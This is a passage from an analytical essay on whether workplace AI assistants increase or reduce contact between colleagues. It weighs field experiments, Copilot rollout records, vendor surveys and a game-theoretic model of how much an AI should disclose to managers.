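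In the experiment, employees with the assistant gained an average of about 7.8 connections in the collaboration network, compared with 1.1 for those without it. In the knowledge network, the gains were 5.2 and 0.8. Both differences were statistically significant. Employees with the assistant reached out to more people, and more people sought them out. The average team at the firm had only seven or eight members, so many of the new connections were probably with people on other teams.

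The effects differed by role. The first version, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, identifies the specialists as technical support staff and the generalists as sales staff. Specialists gained more centrality in the knowledge network, mainly because more colleagues came to them, according to HCL Review. Generalists gained more in output. With the assistant, they handled about 3.6 more projects over the three months, a gain about 2.5 projects larger than the specialists'. One explanation is that an AI can do part of a salesperson's routine work of passing information between people, but can't easily replace a technician who knows why a system fails. That would make the technician more sought after and give the salesperson more time for customers.

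The employees who had AI gained far more connections than the rest. If AI mainly replaced colleagues, they should have ended up with fewer connections, or at least with smaller gains than the rest. This result deserves more weight than what people say they would do in imagined scenarios, because the employees had three months of real work in which to change their habits.

It is less clear why the connections grew. The explanation in the first version of the paper was that AI acts as a "translator", which makes collaboration easier, and as a "knowledge catalyst", which makes individuals more valuable as sources of knowledge. The latest revision keeps the catalyst but replaces the translator with a "self-automator", which frees up time for collaboration. The firm, the 316 employees and the main results are the same in both versions. If those results can support either explanation, they can't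 be used to choose between them, but more detailed results could help. If the assistant worked as a translator, most of the new connections should be between sales and technical support. If it mainly saved time, its users should have spent fewer hours on solitary tasks, and the new connections could be with anyone.

The two versions also describe the random assignment differently. In the first, the researchers assigned whole teams, and in the revision, they assigned members of teams. If they assigned whole teams, the comparison rests on 42 groups, so a few unusual teams could affect it more than one would expect from the figure of 316. If they assigned individual members, people with and without the assistant would have worked side by side. When someone with the assistant approached a colleague without it, both gained a link, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. People with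 the assistant could also have drawn attention away from everyone else, but this probably explains little of the difference, since the group without the assistant gained slightly.

A bigger problem is that the employees who got the assistant also got training sessions, regular messages about it, and public endorsements of it from managers. People learning a new tool have a good reason to talk to each other about it, and this alone could create connections. The network maps that HCL Review describes are consistent with this, since the assistant's users formed a denser core while the other group's network barely changed. Such connections might fade once everyone knows how the tool works, and three months is too short to find out.

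### Better connected or more heavily loaded

The number of connections a person has is a poor measure of how much time each one takes. Cross and colleagues describe two people at a professional services firm, whom they call Vernell and Sharon. Vernell received requests from 95 colleagues and Sharon from 89, so he would look slightly busier on a network map. But only 18% of the people who went to Vernell said they needed more access to him, and the rest were content with the information and introductions he gave them. Among the people who went to Sharon, 40% wanted more of her time. Cross and colleagues find that when this share rises beyond about 25%, the performance of both the person and the group suffers, and the person becomes more likely to leave.

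The specialists in the experiment could have become more like Vernell or more like Sharon. If the assistant helped them answer quickly, or if colleagues arrived with better questions, a few more requests a week might have added little to their workload. If each new connection brought another meeting, the experiment may have made overload worse. The employees with the assistant were more satisfied with their access to knowledge, but they were the ones looking for it. It would be more informative to know how the specialists felt about the extra requests. HCL Review itself warns that such experts may become bottlenecks.

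Checking AI output is the most likely source of extra load, because it falls on the few people who can do it. At the company that Ranganathan and Ye studied, product managers and designers began writing code with AI. Engineers then had to review and correct the code, coach the colleagues who had written it, and complete partly finished changes. Much of this happened in chat threads and quick visits to someone's desk. This is the kind of informal communication that, according to the displacement view, should disappear. It might well appear in a survey as a richer network, although the engineers experienced it as additional work.

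*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) examined what open-source contributors did after the launch of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code. Core contributors submitted fewer code changes of their own, relative to other contributors. The paper reports a 42.9% fall, but its estimated coefficient of −0.357 on a logarithmic scale equals a fall of about 30%. Core contributors also reviewed roughly 6% more of other people's changes, although the evidence for this increase is weak, and spread their reviews over about 5% more projects. Open-source contributors often don't share an employer or a manager who could redistribute the work, so a company may be able to avoid this pattern. Still, the shifts are in the direction the engineers described.

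More connections don't amount to better coordination either. The experiment's reported results don't show whether people got information in time or avoided duplicating work. The number of projects may indirectly reflect coordination if sales staff need technical support to complete them, but it may also reflect faster proposal writing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Collaborate Smarter, Not Harder* warns that companies trying to become more networked often swamp their employees with demands to collaborate. In the release team, the payments developer might welcome eight new people asking for advice in a quiet month, but they would get in the way on the Wednesday when the tester finds the double charge.

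### Whether a general chatbot would do the same

One group in the experiment used an assistant that had company knowledge, and the other had no assistant. Without a third group using a general chatbot, the experiment can't show how much the company knowledge contributed.

A general chatbot should be able to provide some of the proposed benefits. It can save the support writer time by rewriting her release notes. It can also explain standard payment terms to the designer, though it won't know what his company means by "settled". But it can also produce plenty of work for others to check, as engineers at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied found when colleagues used ordinary commercial tools.

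The knowledge catalyst depends more on access to company information. If a salesperson asks the firm's AI assistant about a customer's recurring fault, it can find a message in which a technician fixed that fault last spring. The salesperson learns of the technician and has a reason to call. A general chatbot can suggest likely causes, but it has no record of the technician. If most of the new connections formed this way, a company that buys its staff only a general chatbot should not expect the same result.

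An AI assistant that draws on company knowledge can also reduce contact between colleagues. The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal assistant, Lilli, which *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* describes as a virtual knowledge repository. Lilli answers junior employees' questions directly, so they rely less on senior staff for routine help. But in the scenario experiment by Chow and colleagues, access to company documents made almost no difference to whether people wanted a colleague's help. Whether an assistant brings colleagues together or keeps them apart may depend on whether it shows who solved a problem or presents only the solution.

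## The view that the effect depends on how the AI is set up

People who hold the third view, the set-up view, expect workplace AI's effect on teams to depend on what kind of work people use it for, who can see them using it, and what information it passes from one person to another.

Suppose the app developer asks a shared assistant in the team channel about failed cards. Its answer may be as generic as the private assistant's, but the payments developer can read the exchange and tell him about the retry. For a routine question, it would hardly matter whether colleagues could read the exchange.

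### Who sees the AI's use

The clearest evidence on visibility comes from the scenario experiment by Chow and colleagues, in which private AI use lowered people's inclination to ask a colleague far more than visible use did. Participants' comments suggest why. One wrote that with a shared workspace they could ask for help "without me having to explain it from scratch". Another felt more comfortable asking because colleagues could see that they had already tried. A third no longer had to worry about admitting to AI use. Asking for help after working privately "felt more vulnerable and like more of an imposition". In Clark and Brennan's terms, a visible exchange establishes some common ground before anyone asks for help.

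Studies of people working together on a task also support this view. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), pairs of learners found an AI less disruptive when they shared it than when each had their own. One learner complained that with separate AIs the partners were not working towards the shared goal. *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (2026) reports that programming teams did worse when members started a project with wrong beliefs about how much their partners relied on AI. What students seemed to know about a partner's AI use came mostly from assuming it matched their own, and working together in person did not appear to correct this. These were students, and the link between wrong beliefs and worse performance is only a correlation, but office workers may have a similar problem. For example, a tester who doesn't know which parts of an app an AI wrote can't decide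 which parts to check most carefully.

*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes teams that had trouble combining what their members had produced in private AI sessions. One team received a Claude-drafted summary full of acronyms that teammates couldn't follow. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that private sessions weaken coordination because teammates can't inspect the context behind each other's results.

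### A formal model of what an AI passes on

Sinchaisri and Wang (2026) show mathematically in *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* that an AI can backfire by giving everyone as much accurate information as possible. Their example is a firm with two regional managers, one northern and one southern, who must each decide how far to raise or cut activity in their region.

Each manager alone knows whether local conditions call for more or less activity, and whether he or she leans towards a stronger or weaker response than headquarters would choose. The AI assistant has the same goal as the firm and has access to headquarters' forecast, which determines how large the adjustment should be.

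The firm commits to a rule for what the AI will reveal about the forecast. The AI then gives both managers the same information. Each manager sends a report, which costs nothing and nobody can check, and the AI forwards both reports unchanged. Finally, each manager decides alone what to do.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The forecast, which sets the size of the adjustment | 1.1 or 1.3 |
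| μ | The forecast the managers expect after the AI's message | 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3 |
| X | Local conditions: +1 calls for more activity, −1 for less | +1 in the north |
| T | A manager's leaning: +1 for a stronger response, −1 for a weaker one | −1 in the north |
| h | How strongly the firm's target responds to the forecast | 1 |
| β | The size of a manager's private leaning | 1 |
| γ | The weight on staying in step with the other manager, between 0 and 1 | 0.2 |

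The firm's target for a manager is θhX. The manager's own target is D = (θh + βT)X. If the manager makes an adjustment a, and the other manager makes an adjustment b, the manager's loss is

(1 − γ)(a − D)² + γ(a − b)²

The first part penalizes a manager for missing their own target, and the second penalizes them for failing to coordinate with the other region. The firm's loss has the same form, but it uses the firm's target instead of the manager's and is averaged over both managers.

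The northern manager wants his southern colleague to act as close to his own target as possible, so that he can pursue it and still be coordinated with her. She reads his report, infers what he wants and moves only part of the way towards it, because she has a target of her own. On average, her adjustment shifts by γ/(1 + γ) times the target she thinks he has, which is one sixth when γ is 0.2. He can therefore make her move further by exaggerating his target.

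### Why a precise forecast can make reports less honest

Suppose conditions in the north call for more activity. The firm wants an adjustment equal to the forecast. The northern manager is cautious and wants one that is smaller by 1, while a keen manager would want one that is larger by 1. The table shows how far the northern manager's colleague would move if she believed his report, and how far that would be from his target.

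| What the AI says about the forecast | His target | Her shift if he is honest | Her shift if he claims to be keen | Better for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.017 (misses by 0.083) | 0.350 (misses by 0.250) | Honesty |
| It is 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.050 (misses by 0.250) | 0.383 (misses by 0.083) | Exaggeration |
| It is 1.1 or 1.3, equally likely | 0.2 | 0.033 (misses by 0.167) | 0.367 (misses by 0.167) | No difference |

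When the forecast is 1.1, he wants only a small increase, so exaggerating would push her much too far, but when it is 1.3, exaggerating brings her closer to what he wants. She can work this out, so she stops believing what he says about how strongly he leans. She still believes him when he reports that northern conditions call for more activity, because he has no reason to lie about that, but she can no longer tell how far he will go. If the AI says only that the forecast is 1.1 or 1.3, he gains nothing by exaggerating, and honest reporting remains possible.

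The general result covers cases where every manager agrees with the firm on the direction of the change, which requires hμ to be at least β. Honest reporting of both local conditions and leanings is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither manager gains by departing from it alone, exactly when

μ ≤ (1 + γ)β/h

In the example, this threshold is 1.2. It rises with γ, because a colleague who cares more about coordinating follows a report more closely, so an exaggerated report moves them too far.

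However, managers who know each other's leanings adjust to them, which can pull both away from the firm's target. Sinchaisri and Wang show that the firm gains from honesty about leanings only if γ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Above that, the firm does best to reveal the whole forecast and have the managers report only local conditions. Below it, a less precise forecast can be better for the firm. For example, if the forecast is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.01 to 1.35, and each manager is equally likely to be keen or cautious, the AI should give the exact figure when it is below about 1.10 or above about 1.30. Between those values, it should say only that the forecast is in that range.

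The managers may dislike this policy. Without a forecast, they would expect 1.18, which is below the threshold, so they would always report honestly and adjust to each other. With the AI, they lose this coordination whenever the forecast is above 1.30. The formulas imply that, compared with no forecast, the policy lowers the firm's expected loss by about 0.2% and raises the managers' by about 0.9%. If the managers could refuse the assistant, the firm might have to make the forecasts vague over a wider range to win their consent.

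### What the model depends on

The result holds only if managers' private aims differ from the firm's, because nobody has a reason to exaggerate when β is zero. It also requires that nobody can check the managers' reports. In the release team, the payments developer can't easily overstate how long a change will take if the app developer can read her code. The model therefore fits a dispute over priorities or budgets better than a question about how the retry works.

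The firm must also be able to commit to its rule, and the managers must know the rule and reason correctly about each other. When there are several equilibria, Sinchaisri and Wang select the one that is best for the firm. This matters for the vague message, since the cautious manager in the table does equally well by lying. Repeated work can change the result in either direction. If managers expect low forecasts later, a false claim to be keen will hurt them, but if they expect high ones, it will keep helping them.

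Sinchaisri and Wang point out that a human go-between with the same information and bound by the same rule could do the same job, so none of this is specific to AI.

The gains from vagueness are also tiny when everyone agrees on the direction. In one such case (γ = 0.3), revealing the whole forecast lowered the firm's loss by about 3.3% compared with revealing nothing, and the best vague policy improved on full disclosure by only about 0.07%. Vagueness matters more when some employees want to move in the opposite direction from the firm. With γ at 0.9, holding back part of the forecast cut the firm's loss by about 4.9% compared with full disclosure, but raised the workers' average loss by about 3.7%.

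These percentages are calculated from the paper's theory, and nobody has measured β or γ in a real team. The paper proves that better information from an AI can make colleagues less open with each other, but not that this happens often.

### A survey of software professionals

Annunziata and colleagues surveyed 152 software professionals to look for differences between kinds of work. They asked about AI use, contact with colleagues, and recurring problems in how software teams communicate, such as knowledge that only one person has. They then fitted five statistical models to the answers. Three concerned specialist work, where people seek and share expertise, and two coordination work, where they keep each other informed and align what they do.

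In specialist work, AI use was associated with more consultation between colleagues. Someone one standard deviation higher on the AI scale scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on consultation (coefficients of 0.25 to 0.26). More consultation was associated with less fragmented knowledge and less friction between people of different backgrounds (about −0.23 for each).

AI use in coordination work had no detectable link with how often people communicated, but it was associated with less fragmented communication (coefficient −0.41) and livelier, more responsive discussions (coefficient −0.21 for unhealthy discussions). One respondent said that AI answers the general questions, so the questions that reach colleagues are more specific.

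Annunziata and colleagues conclude that AI complements contact between colleagues in both kinds of work, but in different ways. This supports the set-up view less than it seems to, because "AI use" has an unusual meaning here. In the specialist models, it means knowing which tasks to give to an AI and where one's own expertise goes further, rather than using AI a lot. The link between this kind of use and consultation is plausible, since a developer who knows what an AI can't tell him is likely to know when to ask the payments developer. But we can't infer much from it about someone who takes every question to a chatbot. For coordination work, the survey instead measured how well people worked AI into their routines. The contrast between the two kinds of work may therefore come partly from the different survey questions.

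The evidence is also weak that, in specialist work, discerning use of AI leads to more consultation and, through it, to fewer problems. Each of the two steps was statistically significant on its own, but the combined effect was not (p = 0.12 for fragmented knowledge and 0.07 for friction). The consultation scale had only three questions, and the answers to them agreed poorly with one another. Some respondents described the opposite pattern, including an engineer who wrote that "most of us reach for the AI first before a teammate".

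The survey can't show that AI caused the differences. It recorded each person's answers only once, so it can't show whether anyone consulted colleagues more or less before they had AI. Every respondent also used AI regularly, so they can't be compared with people who work without it. A larger sample would make the estimates more precise but would not fix either problem.

Experienced developers may know the limits of AI better and also talk to more colleagues about their speciality, so the two would go together in a survey even if AI had changed nothing. The influence could also run the other way, if people in a team that talks a lot learn from each other what AI is good for. Annunziata and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and list communication culture, leadership and seniority among the things that might explain part of the pattern. The same person also rated the AI, the contact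 and the team's problems, so someone who is happy at work may have rated all three favourably.

### What one organisation expected and what it found

For *AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture* (2025), Xiao, Hu and colleagues interviewed 15 members of a software organisation that assembles remote teams for short projects. They held the first interviews in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched, and interviewed ten of the 15 again in early 2025.

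In 2023, the interviewees described two persistent problems. The first was that nobody noticed in time when a colleague stopped contributing. In one case, a developer had done nothing for an entire sprint (a fixed period of work, usually a few weeks). The second was poor communication. A project manager called Slack, the team's chat software, "our heartbeat", but sometimes heard nothing from people and didn't know what they were doing.

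They hoped AI would help with both. They expected it to act as a coordinator by warning a team when it fell behind a milestone, detecting when a talkative group went quiet, or showing managers how much communication had changed since the previous week.

By 2025, team members mostly used AI as a private assistant. They wrote code and documents faster with ChatGPT, Claude and GitHub Copilot, but the old problems with teamwork remained. One technical architect said of AI's effect on teamwork, "I wouldn't say it really had a major impact." AI note-takers recorded meetings, but people still sorted out misunderstandings by email and chat.

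Even so, private use affected teams by changing what colleagues expected of each other. One engineer said that a feature that used to take a day now took four hours, and that managers and teammates expected this speed. He was "kind of jealous" that his product manager could now build a simple working screen without waiting for an engineer. People also came to judge colleagues by whether they were open about using AI and could explain the result.

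These findings fit the set-up view. An assistant that helps one person write code can't detect that someone else has stopped working. In 2023, one project manager had already pointed out that much of the relevant information was scattered across private messages, which ChatGPT couldn't read. But the study can't show that a shared system with access to those messages would have worked. The organisation tried using AI to match people to teams, and one product manager concluded that it "wasn't ready for us" because it couldn't account for how people get on. Several interviewees doubted that any AI could account for this.

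The interviewees' doubts may partly reflect the tools available in early 2025. Systems such as Google's Team Agent, which reads a team's chat and can act unprompted, are much closer to what they had imagined. The comparison between the two years is also skewed, because Xiao and colleagues first asked people what AI might do and later asked what it had done. The researchers tried to limit this by reminding interviewees of their earlier statements. All the accounts come from one remote organisation whose members were unusually keen on AI, and nobody observed the teams at work.

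### What the set-up view rules out

Critics can object that this view predicts nothing, because its supporters can blame any fall in contact between colleagues on a bad setup and credit any rise to a good one. The objection is fair whenever supporters choose the explanation after seeing the result. To answer it, they have to say beforehand which features of the setup should increase contact and which should reduce it.

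A company could easily test the effect of visibility by randomly giving some teams a private assistant and others a shared version of the same one. The set-up view predicts that consultation would change differently in the two groups. If it fell equally in both, that would favour the displacement view, while an equal rise would favour the view that AI frees people to work together.

The view also implies that effects should differ between kinds of work. The scenario experiment supports this, since the fall in help-seeking differed between tasks by more than chance would readily explain. But the largest fall was in brainstorming, whereas Chow and colleagues had reasoned that AI might replace coworkers most readily in looking things up and checking drafts.

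The formal model makes the most specific predictions. If colleagues have no private leanings, a more precise forecast should never make their reports less honest. If they have such leanings, they should stop revealing how strongly they lean once the forecast's precision passes the threshold, but still report local facts truthfully. Researchers could test this in a laboratory by paying participants according to the losses defined in the model.

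The looser view that everything about the set-up matters already looks doubtful, because in the scenario experiment it made little difference whether the AI had access to company documents or how much of the task it did. Among people who imagined using AI, help-seeking also did not differ detectably between remote and office workers, between large and small organisations, or by whether the employer offered AI training.

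The claim that the set-up determines the direction of the effect, not just its size, is harder to support. In the scenario experiment, making AI use visible brought help-seeking almost back to its level without AI, but not above it. Employees in the European experiment did gain connections, but the two studies differed in many other ways, so the set-up may not explain the different results. Stronger evidence would be a single experiment in which contact rose under one set-up and fell under another, with everything else the same.

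## Whether people who use AI talk to colleagues less

Researchers have measured contact between colleagues in two ways, which seem to give conflicting results. Company records of emails, meetings and messages show that people with an AI assistant mostly contact colleagues as much as before, or more. In surveys, large shares of workers say they now ask an AI questions they would once have asked a colleague.

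Total contact can grow even as quick questions, such as one about failed cards, disappear, because they are a tiny part of what a company's systems record in a week. The studies also cover different people, tools and years.

### A randomised trial at 66 firms

In the first year after Microsoft released Copilot, its AI assistant for email, documents and meetings, dozens of firms gave it to a random selection of their knowledge workers. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed the workers for six months through records of their activity in the software. The later version of the paper covers 7,137 people at 66 firms. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, but the random selection makes the comparison hard to bias.

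Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Being offered Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours on average, but that includes many people who seldom used it. To estimate the effect on regular users, Dillon and colleagues used the random offer as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing whether people use the AI. Comparing regular users directly with everyone else could mislead, because people who take to a new tool may differ in other ways, such as having fuller inboxes. Their figures imply that the offer turned about 36% of workers into regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. If these people account for the whole saving, they saved an average of 1.3 divided by 0.36, or about 3.6 hours a week each.

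That figure is too high if occasional users also saved some time, because the method attributes all the time saved to regular users. An earlier version of the paper, based on 6,000 workers in the same trial, reported a saving of three hours. The later version's headline figure is two hours, for the 80% of people offered Copilot who used it in the second half of the trial.

People can spend less time on email without having less contact with colleagues. Regular Copilot users replied to about as many email conversations as they would have without it (13.8 a week compared with 14.1), and the margin of error rules out a drop of more than about 6%. Their time in video meetings also stayed about the same, and the margin of error rules out all but a very small drop.

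A companion analysis, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests that much of the time saved was reading time. Copilot users spent 18% less time reading email but replied to roughly the same number of conversations. In the release team, the product manager might read Copilot's summary of a long thread about icons and then reply to the one question the designer asked her.

The trial is less informative about teams in which everyone has an assistant. For the median worker, only about 12% of close colleagues had Copilot. Dillon and colleagues found no significant differences between people above and below that level, but even in the upper group, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had it, and many people had just one such colleague. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed what they could on their own, such as how they handled their inbox, whereas shorter meetings or a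 new division of work would have needed other people's agreement. The main results also leave out chat, where people ask many quick questions.

### What happened as companies rolled AI out

Later studies follow companies that gave out AI without a lottery. Most use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people who got the AI with the change over the same period among people who didn't. Suppose the app developer sends 40 messages a week before he gets an assistant and 44 afterwards. A developer on another team without an assistant goes from 40 to 46 because the whole company is preparing for a launch. Based on that increase, the app developer would have been expected to send six more messages a week, but he sent only four more, so the estimate is that the assistant reduced his messages by two a week.

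This method works only if both developers would have followed the same trend without the AI. If managers give the AI first to people who are about to start a busy project, the estimated effect of the AI will include the effect of the project.

*Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) applied the method to records from Microsoft's office software at several large international companies. People who used the AI more than 100 times in the 20 weeks after adopting it performed 21.2% more productivity actions, such as creating content in Word, and 7.1% more communication actions. That threshold is about one use per working day, so the group includes fairly ordinary users.

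The number of communication actions rises, but their share of recorded activity falls. If the support writer used to perform 200 communication actions and 100 productivity actions a week, she would now perform about 214 and 121, so communication would fall from 67% of her recorded activity to 64%. Counts describes this as a shift toward individual, documentation-focused work. Reading and organising email fell, so the other communication actions must have risen by more than 7.1%.

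More actions don't necessarily mean more conversation. If AI makes messages easier to write, colleagues may send more of them without having more to tell each other. Another problem is that the study identifies heavier users by their AI use in the same weeks that it measures their other activity. Someone with a big report due will probably ask the AI for more help, write more in Word and send more email, all because of the report.

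The most direct test so far is *The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks* (Rizzo, 2026), which used records of more than 12,000 knowledge workers over 13 months while their organisation introduced Copilot in stages. People still waiting for Copilot could therefore be compared with those who already had it. Rizzo estimates that people with Copilot spent more time collaborating across communication channels and had contact with more colleagues. This agrees with the European experiment in which employees with a customised assistant gained connections.

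Rizzo also found that people's networks became less clustered. A network is clustered when a person's contacts also work with one another, as the payments developer's do within the release team. If she starts talking to a lawyer and a salesperson who have never met, her network becomes less clustered. At the same time, people did a larger share of their collaboration with colleagues they already had a strong history with.

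These two changes can happen together. Suppose the payments developer used to spend 10 hours a week with five colleagues, including six hours with the tester and the app developer, whom she has known for years. After she gets Copilot, she spends 12 hours a week with seven colleagues, including eight hours with the same two. She spends more time with colleagues overall and has contact with more of them, but those two now take 67% of that time instead of 60%. The others get an average of 48 minutes each instead of 80, so one of them could truthfully report that she has become harder to reach.

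Rizzo's finding of less clustered networks also counts against the common prediction that AI will make groups more closed. The blogger teaiops argues in *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less* that AI is now amplifying a pattern seen when Microsoft sent its staff home in 2020. Researchers who analysed the records of 61,182 Microsoft employees found that the network became more closed within groups, and that people spent about a quarter less time with colleagues from other groups. Since researchers could detect that change, similar records should also reveal a large change of this kind if AI caused one.

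Rizzo checked the estimates with a second method, which combines an instrumental variable with fixed effects. Fixed effects compare each worker with the same worker at other times, so lasting differences between people, such as how sociable they are, can't distort the result. In a staged rollout, the date a worker's licence arrives is a natural instrument. It works as long as the company didn't give the first licences to people who were about to need their colleagues more.

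Rizzo proposes that contact may grow because somebody has to interpret AI output, verify it and make it acceptable to others. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of this in software development. They used about 300 million records of coding, task tracking and meetings from 718 firms through March 2026. After firms adopted AI coding agents, which can complete long tasks with little supervision, engineers submitted 23% more batches of code for review. The reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often. Some of the comments may have come from AI review tools, but if people wrote most of them, engineers were talking to each other more about the code.

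By contrast, evidence from open-source software, which volunteers and companies write in public, suggests that people who use AI collaborate less. MindLounge's *Who do we ask when we can ask AI?* (2026) describes a 2024 working paper in which developers who got the coding tool GitHub Copilot shifted towards working on their own. The researcher Frank Nagle told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that society will have to manage "this reduction in collaboration". Less able developers, who save the time they would have spent asking senior ones for help, shifted more towards core coding. But open-source contributors can often choose to stop dealing with each other, whereas a tester and an app developer in an office have to coordinate to meet the same release date.

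### What workers report

Surveys give much more direct evidence about the small questions, though companies with something to sell paid for most of these surveys. BetterUp, which sells coaching, worked with the Stanford Social Media Lab to survey just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in the United States. According to SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), 83% reported using AI in place of a colleague to look something up quickly. For routine conversations and check-ins, the figure was 37%. Only 20% habitually went to AI instead of their colleagues.

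The 83% figure doesn't show how often the replacement happens, and some of these people might otherwise have searched the company's files without asking anyone. The 20% who habitually go to AI are a better guide to how many people have changed their routine.

In the same survey, nearly half (49%) said that teammates come to them less often because those teammates ask AI first. SmarterArticles quotes a manager at a building materials company, whom the researcher Zach Mercurio described in *Harvard Business Review*: "No one really asks me anything anymore. They just ask Copilot." People can notice that they get fewer questions, but they have to guess why. A colleague may instead have learned the answer, changed projects, or started asking someone else.

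MyIQ, which sells cognitive tests, surveyed more than 22,000 employees in ten regions in the summer of 2026. MindLounge reports that 74% of the regular AI users among them asked a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague, and 59% asked colleagues for a second opinion less often. Almost half (48%) said spontaneous conversations had become rarer. MyIQ cautions that these results don't establish that AI weakens relationships at work. A larger international study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which teaiops cites, found in 2025 that half of employees used AI instead of collaborating with colleagues.

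Polls about collaboration in general have had much more positive results. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), written for Gallup, which sells advice to employers, reported in November that most frequent AI users saw no change in collaboration, though they spent less time searching and writing. In October, *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reported a global survey in which AI made work more collaborative but added to people's workload.

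Clutch, a marketplace for business services, surveyed 669 regular AI users in the United States in October 2026. According to MindLounge, 57% said AI had created silos on their teams, but 90% said they collaborated with coworkers as much as they did before AI, or more. At least 47% must have given both answers.

The Harris Poll surveyed 1,000 American hiring managers in June 2025 for the staffing company Express Employment Professionals. HRTechCube's *55% of US Employers Say AI May Undermine Workplace Teamwork* reports that 65% thought AI had led coworkers to ask each other for help more often. But among those whose company used AI, 81% believed that employees at least sometimes relied on it instead of approaching a coworker. A parallel survey of 1,000 job seekers is more useful here because they described their own habits. Among those working at companies with AI, 60% said they reached out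 to coworkers more often. In the same survey, 37% said they always or frequently turned to AI instead. These could be almost entirely different people, so AI may have led some workers to reach out to colleagues more and others to do so less.

Workday, which sells personnel software, highlights research in which a third of workers had few or no personal conversations with colleagues. We can't tell how much AI has to do with this without a comparable figure from before AI, or from similar people who don't use it.

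### Lower trust among heavy users

A few surveys also measure how much people trust their team. In *AI can weaken relationships between people*, Werdmuller (2026) writes that people in the BetterUp and Stanford survey who turned to AI instead of colleagues reported at least 20% lower trust and coordination. Werdmuller describes this as a drop that follows when people start asking an AI, but the survey's researchers wrote more cautiously that trust "seemed to erode".

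Cisco found something similar among its own staff in January 2026. Its most active AI users trusted their teams less than occasional users did (Ito, 2026, *AI Is Making the Workplace More Productive — and Less Social*). According to Ito, this is likely because the heaviest users spent more time alone. Cisco concluded that AI can isolate people when they adopt it individually rather than collectively. This conclusion suits Cisco's business, since it sells meeting and team messaging software, but a company also has some reason not to publicize low trust among its own employees.

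It is just as plausible that low trust leads people to use AI more. A developer who doesn't trust a colleague to answer without making him feel stupid has a good reason to ask an AI instead. Heavy AI users may also work alone more, and people who work alone might trust their teams less even without AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people about trust before and after they got an assistant, preferably choosing by lottery who gets one first.

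How people use AI also seems to matter. BetterUp found that people who asked AI for the kind of feedback they used to get from mentors and managers reported worse team coordination and more burnout. Those who used it to draft a delicate email to a peer or rehearse a hard conversation with a boss had more interactions than a year earlier, with the people they managed and with colleagues elsewhere in the company. People who rehearse a conversation with a boss presumably plan to have it, so AI may not have caused much of the increase. Still, a survey that only measures how often people use AI would not distinguish the two groups.

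### Total contact and requests for help

The conflict looks different once the measurements are sorted by what they cover.

| Measurement | Total contact | Questions and requests for help |
|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues, trial records | No detectable change in email replies or meeting time | — |
| Counts, software records | Communication actions up 7.1% | — |
| Rizzo, rollout records | More time and more contacts | — |
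| Kemp, Gallup survey | Most frequent users report no change | — |
| Clutch survey, from MindLounge | 90% collaborate as much or more | 45% ask AI first, 16% a coworker first |
| Harris job-seeker survey, from HRTechCube | 60% reach out to coworkers more often | 37% always or frequently use AI instead |
| MyIQ survey, from MindLounge | 48% have fewer spontaneous conversations | 74% ask AI what they once asked a colleague |
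| BetterUp and Stanford survey, from SmarterArticles | — | 49% say teammates come to them less |

Records and surveys mostly show no fall in total contact between colleagues. The signs of a decline come from questions about asking for help. Similarly, a scenario experiment by Chow and colleagues found a modest drop in how much people wanted a particular colleague's feedback.

A rise in total contact could hide a drop in questions to colleagues. Suppose the app developer has 100 recorded exchanges with colleagues in a week, and ten of them are questions that an AI could answer. If he takes five of those questions to an AI instead and his total still rises to 107, in line with the estimate from Counts, his other contact has grown by 12 exchanges. He might be discussing AI-written code in review, or sending messages that he wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. The records would show more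 contact, although he asks colleagues half as many of the questions that taught him what the payments developer knows.

To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to sort exchanges by purpose, such as questions, reviews, announcements and small talk, and compare each type before and after a rollout. Language models now make the sorting feasible, though employees may object to it.

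Much AI use doesn't involve asking questions. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) finds that writing and editing is the largest activity in Copilot's chat assistant, at more than 20% of the total. If the support writer asks Copilot to shorten a help page, she probably wouldn't have asked a colleague to do it.

Records also leave out what people say aloud. If the app developer used to ask a colleague in person, no system recorded the questions, so the records wouldn't show that they had stopped. The high share of MyIQ's respondents who noticed fewer spontaneous conversations fits this explanation, and comparing remote and office teams would help to test it. Remote workers have to type most of their questions or ask them on a call, so if unrecorded speech accounts for the gap, a fall in questions should be easier to see in their records.

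Company records can also overstate how much less AI users talk to colleagues. Ito describes Daniel Deceuster, a marketing director who used to message designers about small jobs such as turning a rectangular logo into a square one. Now he asks an AI, and he estimates that he interacts with colleagues about half as much. To make up for it, he has started walking over to their desks instead of messaging them, and his company's records would miss those conversations.

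The comparison groups can also hide a loss of communication, just as they might have hidden part of the gain in the European experiment. Suppose the app developer, who has an assistant, stops writing to a payments developer who doesn't have one yet. Both lose the same exchange, so if researchers compare the two, the estimated effect is zero.

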